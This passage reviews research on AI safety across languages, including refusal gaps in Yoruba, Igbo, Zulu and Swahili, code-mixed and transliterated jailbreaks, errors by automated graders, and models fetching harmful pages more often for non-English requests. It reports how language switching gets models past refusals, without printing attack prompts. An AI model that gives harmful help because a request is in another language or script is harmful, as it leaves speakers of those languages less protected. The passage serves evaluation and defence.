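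*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 14 harmful prompts in each of five languages, English and four from West Africa. The model refused about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has around two million speakers. With 14 prompts, a single answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points. Faruna defines the loss of protection as 1 − *R*<sub>L</sub>/*R*<sub>EN</sub>, where *R*<sub>L</sub> and *R*<sub>EN</sub> are the refusal rates in the other language and in English. For Igala that gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the paper reports 0.55, which is 0.90 − 0.35. The other three values have the same error.

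A more serious problem with the design is that Faruna's English prompts are blunt requests, while many of those in the other languages include a cultural or historical setting, so the wording could explain a lower refusal rate. The program that counted refusals also looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed a refusal written in Yoruba. Faruna acknowledges the limits of the refusal counter and the small sample. The benchmark suggests a problem in these languages, but it can't show how much of the drop in refusals is due to language.

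Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, avoided both problems. They used the same 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and two native speakers of each language scored the answers. More than half the prompts were new and dealt with harms specific to Nigeria. The scores cover a sample of 2,160 answers, or about 120 per model and language, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

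| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Pidgin | Unsafe, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Helpful, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% | 32% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% | 5% |

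Five of the six models refused at most 1% of the prompts in Yoruba, though they had refused between 5% and 47% in English. Yet only two of the six gave more harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. Three of the others understood so little Yoruba that they rarely produced anything relevant, while the fourth, Gemini, understood nearly everything and still refused 55% of the prompts. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, four of the six gave more harmful answers than in English.

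The size of the loss varies widely between models. Moving from English to Yoruba more than doubled the unsafe-response rate for GPT-4o mini but did not raise it for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Aziz and colleagues also measured a general fall in refusals across their 23 languages, but a Yoruba speaker could not tell from such an average how much protection a particular model loses.

### Are newer models better?

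Comparing model generations requires the same prompts, languages and graders, and few studies keep all three constant. Deng and colleagues' results allow one such comparison. The unsafe-response rate in low-resource languages fell from 14.92% with ChatGPT to 10.16% with GPT-4, and in Bengali it fell by more than half. *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2024) also tested both models, with less encouraging results. GPT-4 resisted jailbreak templates better than GPT-3.5 but was not markedly better on plain non-English prompts. Later and larger versions of Meta's LLaMA improved on both kinds of prompt.

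The best recent comparison is *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on 670 prompts in English and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models, most of them older, scored 0.03 lower on average on the four-language set. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since English makes up a quarter of the larger set, Gemini's average in the other three languages works out to about 0.49.

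The perfect scores are good evidence that the best models of mid-2026 handle direct harmful requests well in more than one language. Anthropic's own results for seven widely used languages also suggest this. But three languages besides English are too few to represent low-resource languages in general, and a score of 1.00 can't show how a model would handle harder prompts.

Other claims of progress rest on invalid comparisons. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and kept the 47 best translations. Of seven commercial models, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski infer a steep improvement since 2023 from a Swahili rate of 83.49% for GPT-3.5, which they quote from Deng and colleagues.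 That cannot be the rate for plain translated prompts, because Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages averaged 14.92% and Bengali alone was at 28.25%, which leaves at most 16.5% for Swahili. The 83.49% figure is consistent with Deng and colleagues' tests that added a jailbreak instruction.

Results in Zulu are more promising. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the AdvBench prompts, while GPT-4o did so for less than 10% of Marx and Dunaiski's 47 prompts. The two sets of prompts differ, but the older GPT-4 failed at almost the same rate on AdvBench and MultiJail in Bengali, so the choice of test set probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

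In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English but 35 to the same prompts in five other languages, or 9.3% of 375. The paper compares this with the 79% from 2023 and describes the lower figure as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the 79% came from another company's model, on other prompts, and counted the worst result among four languages. Anyanwu and colleagues tested the same Llama model on their own prompts and found 11% unsafe in Yoruba, close to the paper's results, but 34% unsafe in English, where the paper found none. Changing the prompts can evidently affect a model's score more than changing the language does.

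### How useful were the harmful answers?

Yong, Menghini and Bach counted any on-topic engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so an answer could count as unsafe without being much help. They found that many of GPT-4's answers were coherent and harmful when translated back into English, but less detailed and less technical than its answers to English prompts with a jailbreak instruction. They suggest this is because GPT-4 writes better in English. Some of the answers they labelled unclear were misunderstandings. For example, GPT-4 took "script", in a request for computer code, to mean the script of a play.

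Smaller models have more trouble with low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested four models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and found that the models often misread or distorted prompts in Twi and Hausa. They were more consistent in Swahili and most coherent in English.

Anyanwu and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because their native speakers scored harm and helpfulness separately, counting an answer as helpful if it engaged with the substance of the request. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but helpful answers to only 3%, so at least 8% of all prompts got answers that were harmful but not helpful. Sometimes the model just repeated the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers to 31% of the prompts, and at least 11% of all prompts got answers that were harmful but not helpful.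 GPT-4o mini is more worrying, with 41% of its answers harmful and 57% helpful, though the published rates don't show how many were both.

These scores should be read with some caution. The raters were supposed to mark every refusal as unhelpful, but the paper reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 69% of the English prompts and answered 48% helpfully, which adds up to more than 100%.

The loss of protection also depends on the type of request. For harmful instructions, where an answer counted as harmful only if it gave steps someone could act on, the six models together had an unsafe-response rate of 27% and a refusal rate of 52% in both Pidgin and English. The extra failures in Pidgin came from other categories, such as ethnic stereotypes, where 44% of prompts got a harmful answer. Such offensive content takes much less skill to produce than working instructions.

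Weak language skills therefore limit deliberate misuse more than accidental harm. Garbled instructions are of little use to someone planning a crime, but a person who asks about a toxic product in Hausa can still be poisoned by following a simple wrong answer. Deliberate misuse will also become easier as models get better at these languages, unless their refusals improve too. Of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the most Yoruba and was the only one that still refused a substantial share of the harmful prompts, which shows that one model can do both.

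## How much of the measured gap is real?

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in English and 20% in Swahili. The model may refuse less often in Swahili, but the difference could also come from mistranslated requests, misgraded answers or chance. A model that barely understands Swahili can also look safer than it is, because it rarely produces anything useful. These errors can make the measured gap larger or smaller than the real one.

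### Separating the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, made the most thorough attempt to separate them. They gave MultiJail, Deng and colleagues' set of 315 prompts in ten languages, to 16 models from five companies. They ran most models under four sampling settings, which control how much the answers vary, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

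Their method, item response theory, comes from exam design. If a pupil scores 60%, the examiner can't tell from that alone whether the pupil is weak or the exam is hard. When many pupils answer the same questions, the examiner can estimate both. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a probability. The other symbols are:

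- θ, the model's general robustness to harmful requests
- δ, the amount by which that robustness rises or falls in a particular language
- β, the difficulty of the prompt in English
- γ, the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt
- τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else
- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

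In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2 − 0.5) = σ(1.5), or 82%. In a language with δ = 0, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.8, it falls to σ(2 − 1.6) = σ(0.4), or 60%. If τ were zero, it would be 77%. So the language's general effect, γ, accounts for 5 of the 22 percentage points lost, and this prompt's added difficulty in that language, τ, accounts for the other 17.

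The formula alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount gives identical predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most values of τ were close to zero. They devised the selection rule themselves. In a simulation built to resemble their data, where half the prompts had language-specific gaps, 27% of the chosen fixed points had such gaps. Still, τ seems to capture something real, because including it improved predictions of held-back answers from 0.887 to 0.939, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

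### Models that are least safe in English

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of the ten languages. If all ten were equally safe, English would have the highest rate in about six configurations by chance.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
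| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, which is a large difference. DeepSeek's rates are so low that a few prompts could determine which language is least safe. Configurations of the same model behave similarly, so the 22 configurations count as fewer than 22 independent cases. When Zhang and colleagues counted each of the 16 models once, six were least safe in English. The GPT models often followed the familiar pattern, with their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

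A second test used XSafety, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with one answer per prompt. English again ranked last for safety in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones among the 22. The reversal therefore appears on more than one benchmark, but whether a particular model is least safe in English seems to depend on the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the mechanism, but suggest that companies may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. They think it unlikely that the reversal occurs because prompts written in English work better in English. Part of their reasoning is that the reversal recurred on XSafety and appeared only in some model families. The XSafety result is weak evidence against this explanation, because XSafety's prompts were also written in English and then translated.

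Zhang and colleagues' choice of languages and models limits how far their finding extends. The languages with the least data in their study are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which are all better covered than Hmong or Igala. The study also leaves out Zulu, where GPT-4 did worst in 2023. Most of the models are smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. All are models the team describes as closed, because they couldn't afford to test open ones as well.

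### Mistranslated prompts

Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of all 315 MultiJail prompts. They rated 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so 11% were flawed even though human translators had supposedly produced them. The Bengali version of a prompt about car theft asks how to warm up a car, and a prompt about illegal drugs uses the word for medicine. If a model answers the harmless question and the grader marks the answer unsafe, the model appears to have failed in Bengali.

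Such errors matter a great deal for individual prompts. The car-theft prompt alone accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ, each in a different language. Across the whole dataset, though, translation quality had a correlation of only about −0.10 with τ, which means it explained about 1% of the variation. The automatic quality scores used here are crude and agreed only weakly with the native speakers, which would make any real relationship look weaker. But the native speakers' ratings correlated even less with τ, at −0.01.

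Nobody rated the Swahili or Javanese translations by hand. The 1% figure is therefore least certain for these two languages, where it matters most because they had the largest shares of prompts with unusually large gaps.

Poor translation can also hide failures. In a separate test of longer conversations, Marx and Dunaiski found that replacing machine translation with human translation raised harmful-response rates by 28.6% in Xhosa and 30.6% in Zulu. Their low rates for single prompts in Zulu, which suggested progress since 2023, came from machine translations and may therefore be too low.

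### Incomprehension that looks like caution

*TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, counts off-target or uncomprehending answers separately from refusals, as Deng and colleagues did.

Incomprehension barely affects the results for the models Zhang and colleagues tested. Only 0.7% of all answers were invalid or missing. The researchers checked Grok more closely because its apparent safety outside English might have been confusion, and found signs of incomprehension in 4.0% of answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. Excluding those answers raised Grok's unsafe-response rates in these languages by less than a percentage point, and its rate in English was still 6 to 10 points higher.

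Small open models can give far more invalid answers. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same prompts, with GPT-4o as the grader. None of the English answers was invalid, but 94 of the 311 graded Swahili answers (30%) were. Another 129 were unsafe, which is 41% of all graded answers but 59% of the valid ones. Zhang and colleagues exclude invalid answers, which makes little difference when 0.7% are invalid but would matter a great deal at 30%.

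Some studies don't publish enough data to make this correction. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) sorted answers into safe, unsafe and invalid but reported only the unsafe rate, so a low rate in Telugu, for example, could reflect either refusals or gibberish.

### Where automated graders go wrong

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers for work that uses a language model as a grader. Only 33 of 650 papers did so in multilingual or low-resource settings. Many of those relied on a single grader and tended to trust its verdicts too much.

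The government test led by Singapore, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026), shows what can go wrong. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part. They used over 6,000 prompts translated from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking.

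The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and published the results without saying which was which. Human reviewers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant, and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Protection was strongest for intellectual property and weakest against jailbreaking, especially outside English. In Japan's own test, jailbreak attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

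The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay, it disagreed on 5% or less. The Cantonese figure is not fully comparable with the others because the Cantonese set had no jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

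The Japanese team published a full breakdown for 400 answers from each model:

| | Unacceptable according to people | Unacceptable according to the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Model 2 | 30 (8%) | 11 (3%) |

The grader never rejected an answer that people accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. It missed about half of the unacceptable answers from one model and nearly two-thirds from the other. Across the whole exercise, disagreements most often came from answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content.

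Graders make different errors in different languages, so no single correction would fix the results. In Farsi, the grader missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, while in Kiswahili it counted more refusals than people did. The Japanese team reports that the people checking the answers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have hidden some disagreement between them and the grader.

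Other comparisons are more reassuring. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), GPT-4o gave exactly the same score as a native speaker for 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. Agreement was almost equal in the three languages, at 0.72, 0.75 and 0.73, when corrected for chance and with near-misses counted as partial agreement. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a similar corrected figure of about 0.64 to 0.67. People also disagree with one another. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, agreement between native speakers ranged from 0.86 in English to 0.70 in Bengali.

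To check whether grading in the original language had biased its results, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) translated the material back into English and regraded it. Its measure of the downside of safety training changed by at most 0.07 for any model and language, and by almost nothing on average.

Zhang and colleagues found 93 to 97% agreement between GPT-5.2 and two human graders on whether an answer was safe. Agreement was perfect in Swahili, but on only 30 answers, which the human graders read through Google Translate. GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the grader and 9.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a three-point difference between two studies may be due more to their graders than to the languages.

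### One answer per prompt

Most tests record a single answer to each prompt, but a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Suppose a model answers each prompt in a set unsafely 30% of the time, in both Thai and English. With one answer in each language, about 21% of those prompts (0.7 × 0.3) will appear safe in English and unsafe in Thai, and another 21% will show the reverse. The average failure rates will be about equal in the two languages, but chance alone will produce a list of prompts that seem to "fail only in Thai".

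To see how many answers they needed per prompt, Zhang and colleagues simulated results in which a single underlying trait determined how safe each model was. The main pattern in the data accounted for only 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten, so they sampled each prompt ten times. Repeated sampling matters more in low-resource languages, where they found answers less consistent. Migone's study showed that rankings of models are fragile too.

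But chance explains very little of the largest published gaps. GPT-4's 79% failure rate in 2023 combined results from four languages, but four tries in English, at about 1% each, would have produced at most 4%.

### Language and local context

A prompt translated into Korean may still refer to American agencies and places. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, separated the effect of language from the effect of setting. The team prepared 670 national-security and crime prompts in four versions, combining each language, English or Korean, with an American or a Korean setting. Another 565 prompts had no local references, so they needed only an English and a Korean version. Graders scored the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100, giving more weight to more dangerous details.

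The models were safer in Korean than in English. Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, while switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4.

Part of this effect comes from how red-teamers had written the prompts. They had refined their jailbreak tactics against American models, and careful wording can become less effective when translated. Lee and colleagues therefore removed the tactics and left short, direct requests. The average effect of language on how often models complied fell to 0.9 points, but results differed between groups of models. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points, which is the usual gap. Results for the four models developed in Korea were mixed.

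This may help explain the English reversal, since an accurate translation can still weaken an attack. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because MultiJail's prompts are closer to the direct requests than to the elaborate ones. DeepSeek's results are also puzzling, as it was one of the open models that complied more often with direct requests in Korean, yet Zhang and colleagues found it least safe in English.

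Some of the added safety in Korean was general caution, as models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often. But 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful detail in Korean when they did answer. The results cover only one pair of languages, and far more text exists in Korean than in Yoruba or Zulu. Korean was also not safer in every test. In the joint testing exercise, Korean reviewers counted 127 jailbreak cases where the outcome differed between the two languages. The attack succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in the other 29.

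### Harms that translated tests miss

A translated test also covers only harms that someone thought of in English. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Translation?* that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts with very large gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American Social Security number.

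*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) directly compared translated and locally written prompts. It tested guard models in English and seven languages used in Southeast Asia, including Burmese, Tamil and Thai. Its score runs up to 100 and measures how well a guard model ranks harmful items above harmless ones. From English to the other languages, scores fell by an average of 5.7 points on translated prompts and 6.1 points on prompts native speakers had written about local topics. Translated tests therefore gave a fair estimate of the language gap, at least for guard models and when people corrected the translations.

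Guard models scored about 36 points lower on requests for content that breaks local norms or taboos than on general prompts. The drop was the same in English as in the local languages, so most of it can't be due to language. A translated English benchmark would miss this problem. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because this kind of score tends to fall when a test contains fewer clearly harmful items, and this set had more borderline ones.

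### The part of the gap that survives

The largest gaps are real. GPT-4's unsafe-response rates in Zulu and English were 52 points apart in 2023, as judged by humans, and none of the errors described here is nearly that large. GPT-4o mini's higher unsafe-response rate in Yoruba than in English is also hard to dismiss, because native speakers scored the answers and the model understood most of the Yoruba.

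Differences of a few points are much less reliable, because changing the grader or the prompts can produce them. Also, not every model is less safe in languages with less data. Grok was safer in Bengali than in English, and the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested were safer in Korean.

The gap therefore depends on the combination of model, language and type of request. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, which did so badly in Yoruba, gave unsafe answers in only about 6.5% of cases across ten other languages.

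## What happens when a request mixes languages?

A model may have processed plenty of Hindi and English but few sentences that combine them. Gupta and colleagues note that developers have trained language systems mainly on text in one language at a time. A developer that covers ten languages also has 45 pairs to consider, and people mix each pair in different proportions and scripts.

In the harmless message "Main kal office late aaunga" ("I'll come to the office late tomorrow"), "office" and "late" are English, and the rest is Hindi in Latin letters. "Main" is Hindi for "I" but looks like an English word. "Kal" can mean yesterday or tomorrow, and only the verb at the end shows which. People also spell that verb "aunga" or "aaoonga", which may give the model different tokens. Hindi speakers read all three spellings easily, but a model has to learn them from examples, and its safety training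 may contain none.

Mixing languages can also make text easier for a model to understand. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which Latin letters improved performance on some tasks, because models often break words in other scripts into meaningless fragments. A few English words might therefore help a model understand a harmful request, but only testing can show whether it would then refuse more reliably or give a more useful answer.

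### Up to ten languages at once

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024; formally published in 2025) reports an early large test of mixed-language requests. The researchers gave ten models the 315 MultiJail requests, rewritten to mix 7.8 languages per prompt on average, and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. The table gives unsafe-response rates for six of the models.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Javanese | Mixed |
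|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4% | 13.5% | 16.6% | 19.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 18.1% | 19.4% | 21.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 6.4% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 19.0% | 22.5% | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 20.5% | 21.8% | 30.2% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 43.2% |

Five of the six models did worst on the mixed prompts. Their failure rates were much higher than in English, but only 5 to 11 percentage points higher than in Javanese. The comparison leaves out Bengali, the language in which Deng and colleagues found ChatGPT weakest, so the gap between mixed prompts and a model's worst single language may be even smaller. The exception, Claude 3 Sonnet, was safer on mixed prompts than in Korean or Javanese. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained it on these requests, since most of MultiJail comes from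 Anthropic's red-teaming collection.

The unsafe-response rates are less reliable than the comparisons between them. Deng and colleagues recorded 0.63% for ChatGPT on the same English requests for which Yoo and colleagues recorded 15.4% with a later version of GPT-3.5. Different graders probably explain much of the difference. Yoo and colleagues' headline figure, 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, also does not match their table, where all six rates rose by at least 90%. The table gives 46.7% as Qwen's unsafe-response rate on mixed prompts.

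Part of the effect came from models misunderstanding the mixed prompts. GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 99% in English to 54% on mixed prompts, but its unsafe-response rate rose by only 12 percentage points. It gave a relevant response to 67% of the mixed prompts, compared with 89% of the English ones. The six models also had trouble with harmless general-knowledge questions, giving relevant responses to 95–99% of them in English and 78–88% in mixed form.

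The effect varied by type of harm. When requests mixed languages instead of using only English, GPT-3.5's rate of unsafe responses rose from 2% to 17% for requests involving bias and from 24% to 30% for those involving non-violent crime.

Yoo and colleagues then varied the number of languages in each prompt, using only GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Prompts in two languages got unsafe answers more often than prompts in one, and the rate tended to rise with the number of languages and was highest at ten. With the number fixed at six, the rate rose as lower-resource languages replaced others.

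People don't write to chatbots in ten languages at once, so the ten-language prompts are a stress test. Two-language prompts are more realistic, but the result for them covers all 45 pairs of the study's languages. Only nine of those pairs include English, and few people would use some of the others, such as Bengali with Javanese.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite another study of language mixing, in which Song and colleagues found higher bypass rates of 67.23% for GPT-3.5 and 40.34% for GPT-4. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues gives no single-language rates from that study, so the figures don't show how much mixing languages raised the bypass rate.

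### Two languages in one sentence

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, a short synthesis by Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), reports that the unsafe-response rate rises from about 9% in English to about 69% in mixed-language text, and exceeds 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. These figures come from an experiment in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). The experiment tested three small open models on machine-generated prompts that mixed English with one of ten other languages, and GPT-4o judged the answers. One set of prompts covered general topics, and a smaller one covered sensitive topics specific to each culture. The table shows unsafe-response rates averaged over the ten languages.

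| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4B | 9.2% | 67.6% | 36.6% | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 49.1% | 74.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.2% | 72.1% | 74.2% | 84.7% |

The rise in failure rate from 9% to 69% is for one model, Phi-4B, on general topics. Llama's rate on the same prompts rose by 21 points. The rates above 90% for Arabic and Hindi are Llama's on local topics, where it was already failing in English. Its rate rose from 77% to 91% for Arabic and from 80% to 93% for Hindi. There were only about 30 local prompts per language, so each increase amounts to roughly four prompts.

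More surprisingly, Phi-4B's rate on general topics rose from 8% in English to 84% in mixed German and English, even though both languages have abundant training text. A shortage of data in either language probably does not explain the increase. This supports treating mixed-language requests as a separate problem.

The exact sizes of these increases are uncertain. Native speakers disagreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 17% of the answers they checked in Hindi and 20% in Bengali, and nobody checked the other eight languages. The English rates for general topics and the mixed rates also can't rest on the same number of answers, because the English rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 74 prompts and most of the mixed rates do not. Neither problem is likely to account for a rise of more than 50 points, but either could matter for the smallest increases, such as Llama's 6 points in Spanish.

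Many of the published examples are loaded questions about immigrants or other groups, so an unsafe answer is a prejudiced claim rather than working instructions for a crime.

The synthesis also claims that the same weakness appears in text from real users and that a light correction recovers about 80% of the lost safety. The original study contains neither result. All its prompts were machine-generated, and it suggests such a correction without measuring how much safety it would recover.

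### Hindi in Latin letters

Two 2026 studies tested prompts written in another language's script, and their results seem to contradict each other. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) gave three small open models 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B failed on 15% of the Hindi prompts in their normal script and 99% in Latin letters. The same change of script raised Aya Expanse 8B's failure rate in Korean from 14% to 98%.

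Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicJR*, tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found an average jailbreak rate of 75.5% in native scripts, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when a prompt alternated between the two. The rate fell in every language, most in Urdu and least in Tamil. The alternating prompts mix scripts, not languages, so they aren't code-switching.

The two studies define failure differently. *Minionese* counts any coherent answer as a failure unless a guard model labels it a refusal, so even a harmless misunderstanding counts. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B failed on 100% of Yoruba prompts, compared with 11% when Anyanwu and colleagues had native speakers judge its answers to other prompts.

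*IndicJR* compares scripts using harmless tasks inside adversarial instructions. The model has to label its reply as complying, refusing or abstaining, and complying counts as a successful jailbreak even though the reply is harmless. A garbled reply counts as abstaining. A model that can't read Hindi in Latin letters would therefore tend to look less safe in *Minionese* and safer in *IndicJR*. Poor comprehension could explain both results, though neither study tests that directly.

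*IndicJR*'s free-form test includes five openly harmful requests per language, and the 12 models failed to refuse between 12% and 21% of them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that their standardised transliteration may not capture real users' irregular spelling, and that the benchmark doesn't cover the full range of real code-mixing.

*Minionese* also tested sentences that mixed two languages. Llama failed on 82% of the prompts that mixed English and Yoruba, fewer than in Yoruba alone. Mixing in English doesn't always make a model refuse less, at least compared with prompts entirely in a language it barely understands.

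### When the request, the page and the answer differ

Languages can also mix across the parts of a task, even when each part is in a single language. A student might ask in English for a Hindi summary of a Hindi web page, so the model has to work with both languages.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, a study from October 2026, tested ten models on 296 harmful requests. Each request came with a link to a page that directly helped with the harmful goal. The model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, then wrote an answer. The researchers varied the language of the request, the page and the answer separately, and kept the system prompt in English. They tested requests in seven languages, and pages and answers in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili.

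Models fetched the page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in the other six languages. A general rise in tool use doesn't explain the difference. Four closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo.

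Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers, and the models still answered mostly in English. When the researchers then required answers in the page's language, the share of the four closed models' answers that were harmful rose to 57.4%, from 50.3% when the instructions called for English. Both rates cover only cases where the model fetched the page under both instructions. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English.

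The language of the answer caused the difference. Both conditions included an English request and a translated page, so the mixture alone can't explain it. A developer that tests English requests only with English answers would miss this failure, even if some of the pages were in Hindi.

The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 points in Igbo and Swahili, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 gave far fewer harmful answers in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models. Translating the request had a larger effect. Among requests where the model fetched the page in both languages, the four closed models gave harmful answers 19 to 39 points more often to translated requests than to English ones, depending on the language.

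The four smallest models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers when they had to write in Igbo or Swahili, mostly because they couldn't do the task. In an automated audit of their non-harmful answers in those two languages, only 17.9% were real refusals. Most of the others either gave the language as the reason for not complying or were unusable.

The rates are high even in English because every page contained harmful help, so they don't show how often an ordinary search would go wrong. The 7-point rise shrank to 5.4 points when GPT-5.5 was the grader. No native speakers checked the grading in Igbo or Swahili.

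### Everyday users and current models

All of this evidence comes from deliberate tests, and none of the studies sampled real conversations to see how often bilingual people receive harmful answers without seeking them. In the evidence closest to everyday use, some small open models and the 2024 version of GPT-4o gave more unsafe answers when a prompt combined two languages, but those prompts were machine-generated and deliberately harmful.

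*Going PLACES* (2026) uses mixed-language prompts that people wrote themselves, though for red-teaming challenges aimed at image generators. The researchers translated the non-English parts into English and compared the verdicts of ShieldGemma, a guard model, on the two versions. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of the prompts only in English, passing them in their original mixed form. Because it labelled more than 90% of the prompts safe in either form, it missed at least a fifth of the prompts it would have flagged in English.

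Few tests of mixed-language text cover current models, and none of those described here includes the strongest models of late 2026. There is no published figure for how reliably these models refuse harmful requests in mixed-language text.

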